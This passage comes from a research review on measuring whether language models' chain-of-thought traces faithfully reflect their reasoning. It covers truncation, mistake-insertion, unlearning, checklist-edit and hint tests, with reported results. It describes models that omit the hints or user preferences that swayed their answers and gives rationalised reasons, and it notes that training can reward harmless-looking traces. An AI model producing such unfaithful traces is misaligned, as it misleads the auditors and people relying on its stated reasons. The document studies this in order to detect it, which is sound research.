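Soundness is on the list of jointly necessary requirements, but it fits awkwardly with the others. Barez and colleagues do not strictly insist on it, and under *FaithCoT-Bench* a trace with a mistaken step can also count as faithful. Soundness is better understood as something we want from the model's reasoning than as a requirement for a trace to be faithful to that reasoning.

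Each of the other three requirements involves a matter of degree, although they look like pass-or-fail conditions. Barez and colleagues write that the more freely one can alter a step without affecting the conclusion, the more trivial the step is, so causal relevance is a scale. Completeness covers only "critical" factors, so someone has to decide how large an effect counts as critical. Most people would let the trace omit a factor that raises the probability of refusal from 50% to 51%, but not one that raises it from 50% to 90%. The definition doesn't specify where between these two an omission makes the trace incomplete.

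Barez and colleagues also grade failures by what a reader can still learn from the trace:

| Failure | What happens | What the trace is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-driven rationalisation | Something in the prompt sways the answer, and the trace gives other reasons | Actively misleading |
| Silent error correction | The trace contains a mistake that the model does not carry through to its answer | Partially useful: the answer is right, but the written route to it can be wrong |
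| Latent shortcut | The answer comes fully or partly from a route that the trace leaves out | Useful if other methods confirm it: the trace is incomplete but not false |

They also describe a "causal" trace, in which every written step contributes to the answer but which may omit some important influences. They rank it below a faithful trace and above one with irrelevant steps. They suggest estimating how faithful traces are on different tasks, since models may depend more on their traces on hard ones. This is similar to Jacovi and Goldberg's grading of faithfulness by model and task.

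Is the standard still too strict? People also give reasons for their decisions that are not the real ones, and we don't usually demand that they prove otherwise. Barez and colleagues offer three replies:

1. In critical fields, we can check what people say against other evidence, such as official documents and licences. People often use reasoning traces without any such check.
2. People are not normally trained to keep their stated reasoning separate from their real thoughts. Developers can train a model to do this, deliberately or by accident, for example by rewarding it for traces that look harmless.
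3. Law and morality prevent us from inspecting people's thoughts at will, with brain scans or lie detectors. We may inspect a model's internal states, which makes it feasible to aim for traces that match them.

The second reply is the strongest because it gives a reason to expect models' explanations to be worse than people's in a way that readers would not notice. The first supports checking traces against other evidence as much as it supports demanding faithfulness, and an auditor can compare a model's loan decision with the application file as easily as a clerk's. The third shows that we are allowed to look inside a model, but not that we can understand what we find. Barez and colleagues note that even experts can find the results of current tools hard to interpret.

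All three replies support a high standard, but none shows that it must be pass-or-fail. We could hold models to a higher standard than people and still measure how far each model falls short.

### When mostly accurate is not good enough

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) starts from nearly the same premise as Jacovi and Goldberg but draws a very different conclusion. Rudin discusses black boxes, which are models that are secret or too complicated for people to understand, and the simpler models that researchers build to explain them by imitating them. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, we could use it instead, so it must be inaccurate somewhere.

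If the simpler model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot trust any of the explanations. Rudin argues that the user then cannot trust the black box either. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. In high-stakes decisions, even one false positive or false negative could be too many.

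An explanation model that matches the original model's predictions 90% of the time gives the wrong reasons in at least 10% of cases, and could give them in every case. Rudin describes a black box that predicts from age and criminal history whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a simpler model could imitate it fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The explanation would be false even when the predictions matched, because the black box does not use race.

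Rudin recommends models simple enough to be their own explanation. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict reoffending, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate.

Only part of this argument applies to reasoning traces. A trace is something the model can use to reach its answer, not a second model that imitates the first, so even a perfectly faithful trace need not make the model redundant. But the point about trust still applies. If one trace in ten leaves out the real basis for a decision, and nobody knows which, an applicant refused a loan cannot rely on the trace in their own case.

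Traces that are sometimes wrong can still be useful. Someone studying how often a bank's model bases its decisions on debt could use traces that are right nine times out of ten, as long as the errors were not all in the same direction. The same traces may not be reliable enough to justify a single decision.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers critics of approximate explanations by arguing that all scientific models simplify, including the interpretable models that Rudin prefers. An approximation can give insight if its users know where and how it departs from the truth. This seems correct, but it concedes much of Rudin's point, because Rudin worries that users don't know which explanations are wrong. They would need tests to find out whether a reasoning trace is wrong.

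Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that an explanation should be judged by which falsehoods it contains. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it.

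Sullivan applies a view of idealisation on which an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A trace for a loan decision could then describe the model's arithmetic inaccurately, but it could not leave out the applicant's postcode if the postcode changed the decision. Sullivan finds that the leading methods often fail this test. The test is close to the completeness requirement of Barez and colleagues, though Sullivan reaches it by defending falsehoods in science.

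Some replies question Rudin's alternative instead. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, the part of a language model that determines how much weight each word gives to the others. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes the same criticism of many designs that were supposed to be interpretable. The criticism is weaker for a list of three rules, because a person can work out the prediction by hand, but nobody knows how to replace a language model with such a list. Barez and colleagues report that language models designed to be easier to interpret currently perform worse, and that they would have to be impractically large to make up the difference.

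Other critics have called explanations added after the fact "fool's gold". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. One of their points is that the explanations can themselves be biased, which makes it harder to detect bias in the medical system. This objection concerns errors that all point in one direction, which an average such as 90% does not reveal.

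### One scale with a cut-off, or several measures

One way to combine the two positions is to measure faithfulness on a scale and then set a cut-off. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction, a description qualifies if its score passes a threshold, η, which depends on what the description is for. They suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input, while perfect faithfulness matters less for others. The result is still pass or fail, but the all-or-nothing standard becomes one possible threshold.

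A cut-off for faithfulness requires a single measure, and faithfulness may not have one. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, split it into two properties. Consistency is the extent to which cases given the same explanation get the same decision. Sufficiency is the extent to which all cases that fit an explanation get the same decision, even if the system explained some of them differently.

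Suppose a lender's model explains 100 decisions by citing three missed payments, and 98 of those decisions are refusals. The explanation is then highly consistent. But suppose 200 applicants had missed three payments, and the model refused only 120 of them, or 60%. Something else must have separated the applicants who got loans from those who did not. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that both measures depend on the data. If different people applied next year, the figures could change even though the model had not.

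The requirements of Barez and colleagues could also be measured separately, as the share of steps that make a difference, how strongly the answer depends on the trace, and which critical factors the trace discloses. A trace is more faithful than another if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If each trace does better on a different measure, we can't say which is more faithful without deciding how much each measure matters, just as there was no single ranking of the contributors to a paper.

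However, an auditor can set a minimum for each measure instead of relying on a single ranking. This keeps the main advantage of requiring all the conditions together, since a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. A program whose only instruction is to return "refuse" would score 100% for dependence and 0% for disclosing the reasons. Its average would be 50%, the same as a trace that did moderately well on both, but the applicant could not learn from it why the model refused the loan.

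## How much the answer changes when the trace is altered

Researchers usually measure how strongly an answer depends on its trace by altering the trace, running the model again and comparing the answers. Counterfactual sensitivity is how often, or how far, the answer changes. The result depends heavily on which alteration the researcher makes and on how large a difference between answers counts as a change.

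### Four ways to alter a trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that researchers still use. One of their questions concerns an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of them own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians have at least four? The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. The tests alter a trace like this one as follows:

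1. Cutting it short. The researcher keeps only the first part of the trace and makes the model answer at once. They repeat this for every length, from no sentences to all of them. If the model gives the same answer throughout, the missing sentences made no difference.
2. Inserting a mistake. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error. The original model then writes the rest of the trace from that point and answers. In the TV example, 24% became 20%. The model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
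3. Replacing it with filler. The researcher swaps the whole trace for a row of dots. If dots helped as much as a trace does, the benefit would come from the extra computation and not from anything the trace says.
4. Paraphrasing. A second model, which has not seen the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from there. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may have carried information that a human reader would miss.

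For paraphrasing, an unchanged answer is the good result. For the other three, a changed answer suggests that the model was using its trace.

Lanham and colleagues found that replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy on any task, and that paraphrasing it hardly lowered accuracy. So traces did not seem to help this model through hidden computation or information hidden in their wording. The results of the other two tests varied widely between tasks.

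### The area over the curve

Cutting the trace at every length produces a curve. Suppose a model writes traces of four sentences, with these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the whole trace | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Different answer | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between the "same answer" curve and a horizontal line at 100%. Each sentence takes up a quarter of the width. If we join the points with straight lines, the average gap is 55% over the first quarter, then 40%, 20% and 5%, so

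AOC = ¼ × (0.55 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.30

A score of 0 means that the model gives the same answer wherever we cut the trace. The score also depends on the rule for measuring the area. If we average the gaps at the four cuts, the same data give 0.375, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the researchers used the same rule.

Lanham and colleagues applied the measure to an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each question, they collected 100 traces with an average length of four sentences. They also calculated a similar score for traces with inserted mistakes.

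| Task | AOC, cutting short | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
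| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on the three science tasks. Traces can also change answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, they raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest AOC. They must have corrected some wrong answers while making some right ones wrong, or replaced one wrong answer with another.

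Later models show a similar spread. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, *CASE* gives an AOC of 0.03 on ARC-Easy and 0.30 on LogiQA. For a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the figures are 0.10 and 0.57. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) measures how often the predicted answer changes as the trace grows, and how much text the model writes after the answer has settled.

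As with models A and B, two models can have the same average score but depend on their traces in very different ways. Suppose half of model C's answers stay the same wherever we cut its four-sentence traces, even before the first sentence, and the other half change unless the trace is complete. Its AOC is 0.44, the same as the score on AQuA. Model D never reaches its final answer with fewer than two sentences, reaches it 75% of the time with two, and always reaches it with three. Its AOC is also 0.44, even though all of its answers depend on the trace.

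### Model size and the accuracy confound

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computing time, they compared only the answers each model gave with the whole trace and with no trace. The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other model, larger or smaller, on six. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the problem was easier. The researchers suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might do better with a less capable model.

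Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. They noticed that a small model that cannot do a task often picks the same letter whatever the question. Its answer is then the same with and without a trace, which makes it look unfaithful when it may only be biased toward that letter.

Their correction uses a second figure, N. They shuffle the answer options and record how often the model, working without a trace, picks the same letter as before. Then

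corrected unfaithfulness = (share of answers that are the same with and without a trace) / N

On questions with four options, a model that always picks A scores 100%/100% = 1. A model that always finds the right answer, with or without a trace, scores 100%/25% = 4, because shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter a quarter of the time. The uncorrected measure gives both models 100%.

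The correction removed most of the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models. But in the Llama 2 family, larger models still depended less on their traces. The turning point was at about 1 billion parameters in one family and below 7 billion in Llama 2, so it was not always at 13 billion.

The corrected score also rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% for the uncorrected score. Bentham and colleagues doubted the measure because it would imply that models reason unfaithfully whenever they do a task well. But the correction itself probably produces part of this correlation. As a model gets better at a task without a trace, N falls, and dividing by a smaller number gives a higher score. This is why the two models in the example score 1 and 4 although neither changed any answers.

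High accuracy also limits how high the uncorrected measure can be. On ARC-Easy, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace. It must have been right both times in at least 92% of cases, so the trace could have changed at most 8% of its answers. On AQuA, where the accuracies were 28% and 43%, there is no such limit. A low score on an easy task therefore shows that the model could usually reach the same answer without its trace, but it may still have used the trace when it had one.

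### Removing a step from the model's memory

Deleting a sentence from a trace leaves the model's own knowledge intact, so the model may be able to fill the gap. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the knowledge as well. Unlearning is extra training that makes a model less likely to produce a given text. Their procedure has five steps:

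1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a trace, and keep the question only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the trace into sentences.
3. For each sentence, take a fresh copy of the model and train it to unlearn the content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers. The training changes only a part of the model that seems to store facts.
4. Check that the sentence has become less likely, that the copy still answers 20 other questions from the same dataset as before, and that its general knowledge is intact.
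5. Ask the copy the original question, without a trace, and see whether its answer has changed.

Across four small models and four datasets, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces. In 12 of the 16 model-dataset combinations, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. For Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 18%. Tutek and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, because a model may have several ways to reach an answer and unlearning may block only one.

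Some of the changes will be accidental. For the same model and dataset, unlearning one sentence also changed 2.3% of the answers to other questions. The traces had about five sentences each, so if accidental changes are independent, about 11% of traces would pass because at least one sentence happened to change the answer. Accidents would not explain most of the 44%, but longer traces would pass by accident more often.

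Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. Unlearning can target only what the trace spells out, so it misses information that shaped the trace without appearing in it. If a loan model writes about income because of the applicant's postcode, unlearning the sentence about income won't reveal the postcode's role.

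The unlearning test is better evidence that a trace describes what the model relied on than that the answer depends on the trace. The altered model answers without writing a trace, so a changed answer shows that the model was relying on knowledge that the trace also states, but not that it read that knowledge from the trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that the test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace. A trace can therefore pass the test even if the answer never depended on its text.

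### The cut-offs inside a yes-or-no result

Tutek and colleagues call a trace faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. Suppose a model has a 90% probability of refusing a loan and writes a trace of five sentences. After it unlearns each sentence separately, the probability of refusal is 88%, 85%, 55%, 45% and 89%. Only unlearning the fourth sentence takes the probability below 50% and changes the answer, so the trace is faithful by this rule. Other rules can lead to the opposite verdict on the same data.

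| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one step changes the decision | Faithful |
| Every step changes the decision | Unfaithful |
| Share of steps that change the decision | 20% |
| Average fall in the probability of refusal | 18 percentage points |

The third sentence lowers the probability of refusal by 35 points, but this counts as no change under the first three rules because refusal is still the more likely decision. Under the same rules, a fall from 51% to 49% would count as a full change.

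Tutek and colleagues therefore also report the change in probability for each step. Sun and colleagues use the share of steps that change the answer, and they score the four trace edits by how much the answer's probability changes rather than whether the answer flips. Barez and colleagues require every step to make a difference, and few long traces would meet that requirement if "a difference" meant a changed answer.

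The choice of edit affects the result, as does the cut-off. Sun and colleagues trained three small models to do better on one of the four edit tests, then tried them on the other three. Scores on the other tests improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the training had no effect on the other tests, about 36 of 72 would improve by chance. So the tests have something in common, but a model can improve on one without improving on another.

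### Does the decision follow an edited checklist?

When a trace is written in ordinary prose, it is often unclear what answer an edited version should lead to. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the model fills in a structure, such as a checklist, before it decides, and a fixed rule then determines the right decision. When grading a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks six to eight statements true or false, and the grade is the sum of their weights. If a researcher changes one entry from true to false, the rule gives the correct new grade.

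The test uses two scores, computed over N cases. In each case, m is the structure the model wrote, y is its decision, m* is the edited structure, and y* is the model's decision when given m*. C is the rule that turns a structure into a decision, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*]

F_ID is the share of cases in which the original decision matches the original structure. F_Strong is the share in which this holds and the new decision also matches the edited structure. If 80 of 100 decisions match at first and 55 of those also match after the edit, F_ID is 0.80, F_Strong is 0.55 and the gap is 0.25. The gap is the share of cases in which the decision appeared to follow from the structure but did not match it after the edit.

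These are the results for Qwen3 32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Task | What the model writes first | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | True/false rubric | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 0.66 | 0.24 |

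Across 12 open models, the average gap was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the tasks. It was smaller for statements about tables, where the models' decisions seldom matched their own queries to begin with, which limited how large the gap could be. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, had the widest gap, with an F_ID of 0.74 and an F_Strong of 0.16 when it predicted a program's output. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that write a long trace first.

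A model might fail this test because it ignores the edited structure or because it cannot apply the rule correctly, for instance because it adds up the weights wrongly. Somov and colleagues therefore gave eight models a tool that applied the rule. The models only had to pass the structure to the tool, and its output became the decision. In most cases the gap fell below 0.03, and the researchers conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the computation.

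That seems right for the chemistry rubric, where the larger models had smaller gaps even without the tool, but it is less convincing for the programs, where some of the most capable models had the largest gaps. Somov and colleagues think these models worked out the output directly from the code and ignored the edited record. The tool would hide this behaviour as well as prevent calculation errors, because the model only has to copy. It makes the decision depend on the structure by design, as do the solver systems that run a model's reasoning as a program.

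### Which steps matter

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the importance of individual steps without editing them. They stop the trace just before a step and let the model continue 50 times, recording how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same from just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

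Here s is the text before the step, a is the step, V is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q is that chance after a is added. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it probably raises or lowers this chance by more than 0.1.

In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check for a mistake, introducing the two checks with almost interchangeable sentences. The first check, of the problem's set-up, did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second, of one point's coordinates, uncovered a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

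Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps when Qwen3 1.7B solved mathematics problems without its long reasoning mode. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. The best model did better than chance, but reached only a ninth of the score achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the achievable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. This difference may be partly because a wrong answer often appeared suddenly in the last step, which is easy to spot.

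In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, people did little better than chance on a related task, which concerned a step's effect on another sentence. The new result extends that finding to language models and to a step's effect on the final answer. An auditor who underlines the steps that seem important in a trace will probably underline many that had no effect on the answer.

### Why dependence is higher when the task needs the trace

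If a model can answer from the prompt alone, altering its trace has little effect on the answer. Lanham and colleagues found that the tasks with the lowest accuracy without a trace had the highest AOC, with TruthfulQA the only clear exception. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while responses to easier problem sets did so less often.

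Tasks differ in other ways too, but two experiments held the questions fixed. *CASE* prevented Llama 3.1 8B from drawing directly on the words of the question while it produced its answer, but left the answer options available. Without any retraining, the model's AOC on ARC-Easy rose from 0.03 to 0.27, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 92.2% to 93.4%. The traces had already contained enough information to support the answers, but the model had not needed them when it could use the question directly.

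Du and colleagues instead made the answer easier to get from the prompt. They gave Qwen3 1.7B 100 moral dilemmas, with and without a line suggesting an answer. The share of responses containing a consequential step fell from 58% without the line to 15% with it. When the line was included, the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time.

On a fixed task, the answer should therefore depend less on the trace as models improve. Among the three Qwen3 models tested, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest. An auditor cannot reuse a score from an older model, or from harder cases than the ones under review. A lender's model may depend on its trace when assessing a complicated business loan but hardly use it for a routine overdraft.

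### Are the edits a fair test?

Altering a trace can overstate how much the answer depends on it, as well as understate it, because strange text can change an answer by itself. Lanham and colleagues suspected this when long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks. In *CASE*, Qwen3 8B almost always kept its ARC-Easy answer when researchers cut its trace short (an AOC of 0.02), but changed its answer 54% of the time when they replaced the trace with dots. Since the model could answer without the trace's content, the dots themselves probably disrupted the answer. Tutek and colleagues add that a planted mistake may lead a model to follow the false text instead of the reasoning it would otherwise have used.

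The resampling method of Du and colleagues avoids strange text because the model writes every continuation itself, but it can miss steps that the answer requires. Suppose a strong model evaluating a logical expression would work out the same intermediate value every time it started again. The step that states this value has an advantage of zero, even though a different value might have led to a different answer. Resampling measures what a step adds to what the model was already likely to do. Finding out what would happen if the step were different requires editing it.

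A second objection is that ignoring a planted error may be good reasoning. If the trace says 20% and the question says 24%, a careful reader goes back to the question. In the mistake test of Lanham and colleagues, the model writes the rest of the trace after the error, so it may correct the error openly. The answer then stays the same, which lowers the faithfulness score, even though readers can see from the new trace how the model got there. If the model corrects the error silently, the answer also stays the same, but the trace misleads readers. Researchers could tell these cases apart by reading the continuations.

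The same objection applies to edited checklists, because Somov and colleagues' standard prompt did not mention that the checklists might have been changed. But unclear instructions explain only part of the problem. When Qwen3 8B was told to give the checklist priority, F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.62 for chemistry marking but did not rise for factual claims, where an even firmer instruction lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21. For Llama 3.1 8B, both instructions lowered the score on two of the four tasks. Training the models to follow edited structures worked better overall, but it barely changed how well Qwen3 8B followed edits when checking claims.

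Good judgement doesn't seem to explain the rest either. If models ignored edits because they recognised errors, they should follow corrections more readily than planted mistakes, but Somov and colleagues generally found the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers could make corrections only where a model had filled in the structure wrongly, and those cases may have been harder.

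A fairer edit would change something that the prompt leaves open. For example, if the application supports either reading, a researcher could replace "The applicant's income looks stable" with "The applicant's income looks unstable". The model would have no error to correct, so error correction could not explain its decision if it stayed the same.

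## Whether the trace reports what changed the answer

Altering a trace can show that an answer depends on it. But a trace may affect the answer and still leave out where a decisive number came from, as it did when someone added a false line to the triangle problem. To look for such omissions, researchers instead add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it.

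### The hint test

In the hint test, the addition is a suggested answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice exam questions. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a wrong answer picked at random. For example, the prompt might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
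3. Keep the case only if the model's answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Ask another language model, acting as judge, whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

The disclosure rate is then

(cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint) / (cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one)

Young collected about 30,000 answers using five kinds of written hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those (69.7%).

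The third step is necessary because a trace need not mention a hint that made no difference. But this step still counts some switches that the hint didn't cause, because a model that is unsure of a question may answer differently each time and sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. If the hint caused 90 switches and chance caused 10, a model that disclosed all 90 would have a disclosure rate of 90% when it should be 100%. Researchers can estimate the number of chance switches by asking each question twice without a hint.

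The disclosure rate measures only how often traces acknowledge a planted hint. Whether or not a trace acknowledges the hint, the rest of its account may be accurate or inaccurate. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answer depended on the trace.

A model's disclosure rate also doesn't show how easily hints sway it. In Young's experiment, the disclosure rate was 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash and 68.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. But hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often (44.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for Seed). Multiplying the share of answers changed by the share of those changes left undisclosed gives the rate at which hints changed answers without disclosure, which was about 14% for both models.

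### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models prompts containing features that favoured a particular answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. As Young recounts, these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their traces.

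In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it. Rewarding models for correct results raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off.

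Young's 2026 rates are mostly higher, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, but this probably doesn't show progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the company running the model may have updated it. The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained only 7% of the variation between models. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

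The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint said | Changed answers | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

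The overall rate therefore depends on the mixture of hints. If each kind of hint counted equally, the rate would be 63.3% instead of 69.7%. Acknowledgment was less common for social pressure than for rule-breaking, so a model that reliably mentions a leaked answer key may still fail to mention a customer's opinion. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

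All these hints appeared in the user's message, but a model working as an agent also reads emails, files and search results retrieved with software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the hint's source matters. They gave 15 downloadable models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's preferences. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's result, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

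Gema and colleagues measured how often, among answers that followed the preference, the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. This is a stricter measure than whether the trace mentioned the preference. For all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a user message. It was also lower for all 15 when the evidence was raw material. In a separate test, eleven of the models had to identify the preference from the evidence, and all eleven were right more than 80% of the time, so they could generally understand the evidence.

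However, some of these omissions may not be real. The researchers kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. That suggests the evidence prompted the model to take a side, but not that it determined which side. Each preference had two sides, and only about half of the answers followed it (43% to 58%, depending on the condition), so some may have matched by chance. If models used evidence from tools less, more of those matches would be accidental, which would also lower the disclosure rate.

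Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by at most 7 percentage points. Asking them to say where relevant information came from narrowed the gap for seven models, but for some of these, this was partly because they more often followed preferences in the user's message without saying so.

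An auditor also needs the trace itself, because the final answer reveals much less. Young found words related to the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. This gap alone doesn't establish Young's suggestion that models suppress acknowledgement of the hints, because final answers usually leave out most of what is in the trace.

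### From a yes-or-no score to a correlation

The hint test doesn't detect influences that shift the model's answer probabilities without changing its answer. It also doesn't penalize a trace that mentions everything. A similar 2023 test by Atanasova and colleagues has the same problems. It inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word.

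Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. They also objected to the cut-off. As in the unlearning test, a rise from 49% to 51% can count as a change while a rise from 1% to 49% does not.

Their alternative first measures how far each word shifts the probabilities of all the possible answers:

I = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

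P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. This quantity, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. When there are only two possible answers, it is the size of the change in the probability of either one.

The researchers then set M to 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. The faithfulness score is the correlation between I and M over many insertions:

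Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²]

Here Ī and M̄ are averages. The score is positive if explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects, and around 0 if their mentions are unrelated to the effects.

Suppose a researcher inserts one word into each of four loan applications, and compares two sets of explanations, A and B, for the same decisions:

| Word | Probability of refusal | Shift | Decision changes? | A mentions it? | B mentions it? |
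|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overdue | 20% → 90% | 0.70 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nearby | 49% → 51% | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | No |
| seasonal | 1% → 49% | 0.48 | No | No | Yes |
| blue | 10% → 10% | 0.00 | No | Yes | No |

Two words changed the decision. A mentions both and scores 100% on the yes-or-no test, while B mentions one of them and scores 50%. But B mentions both words with large effects and no others, while A omits one of those and includes two that had little effect. The correlation is −0.35 for A and 0.97 for B.

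Llama 2 70B showed a similar pattern when it wrote explanations after its answers. On common-sense questions, the explanations mentioned 76% of the words that changed the answer, compared with 71% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation was lower for the common-sense questions, at 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the sentence task. Explanations for the common-sense questions tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned words whether or not those words affected the answer.

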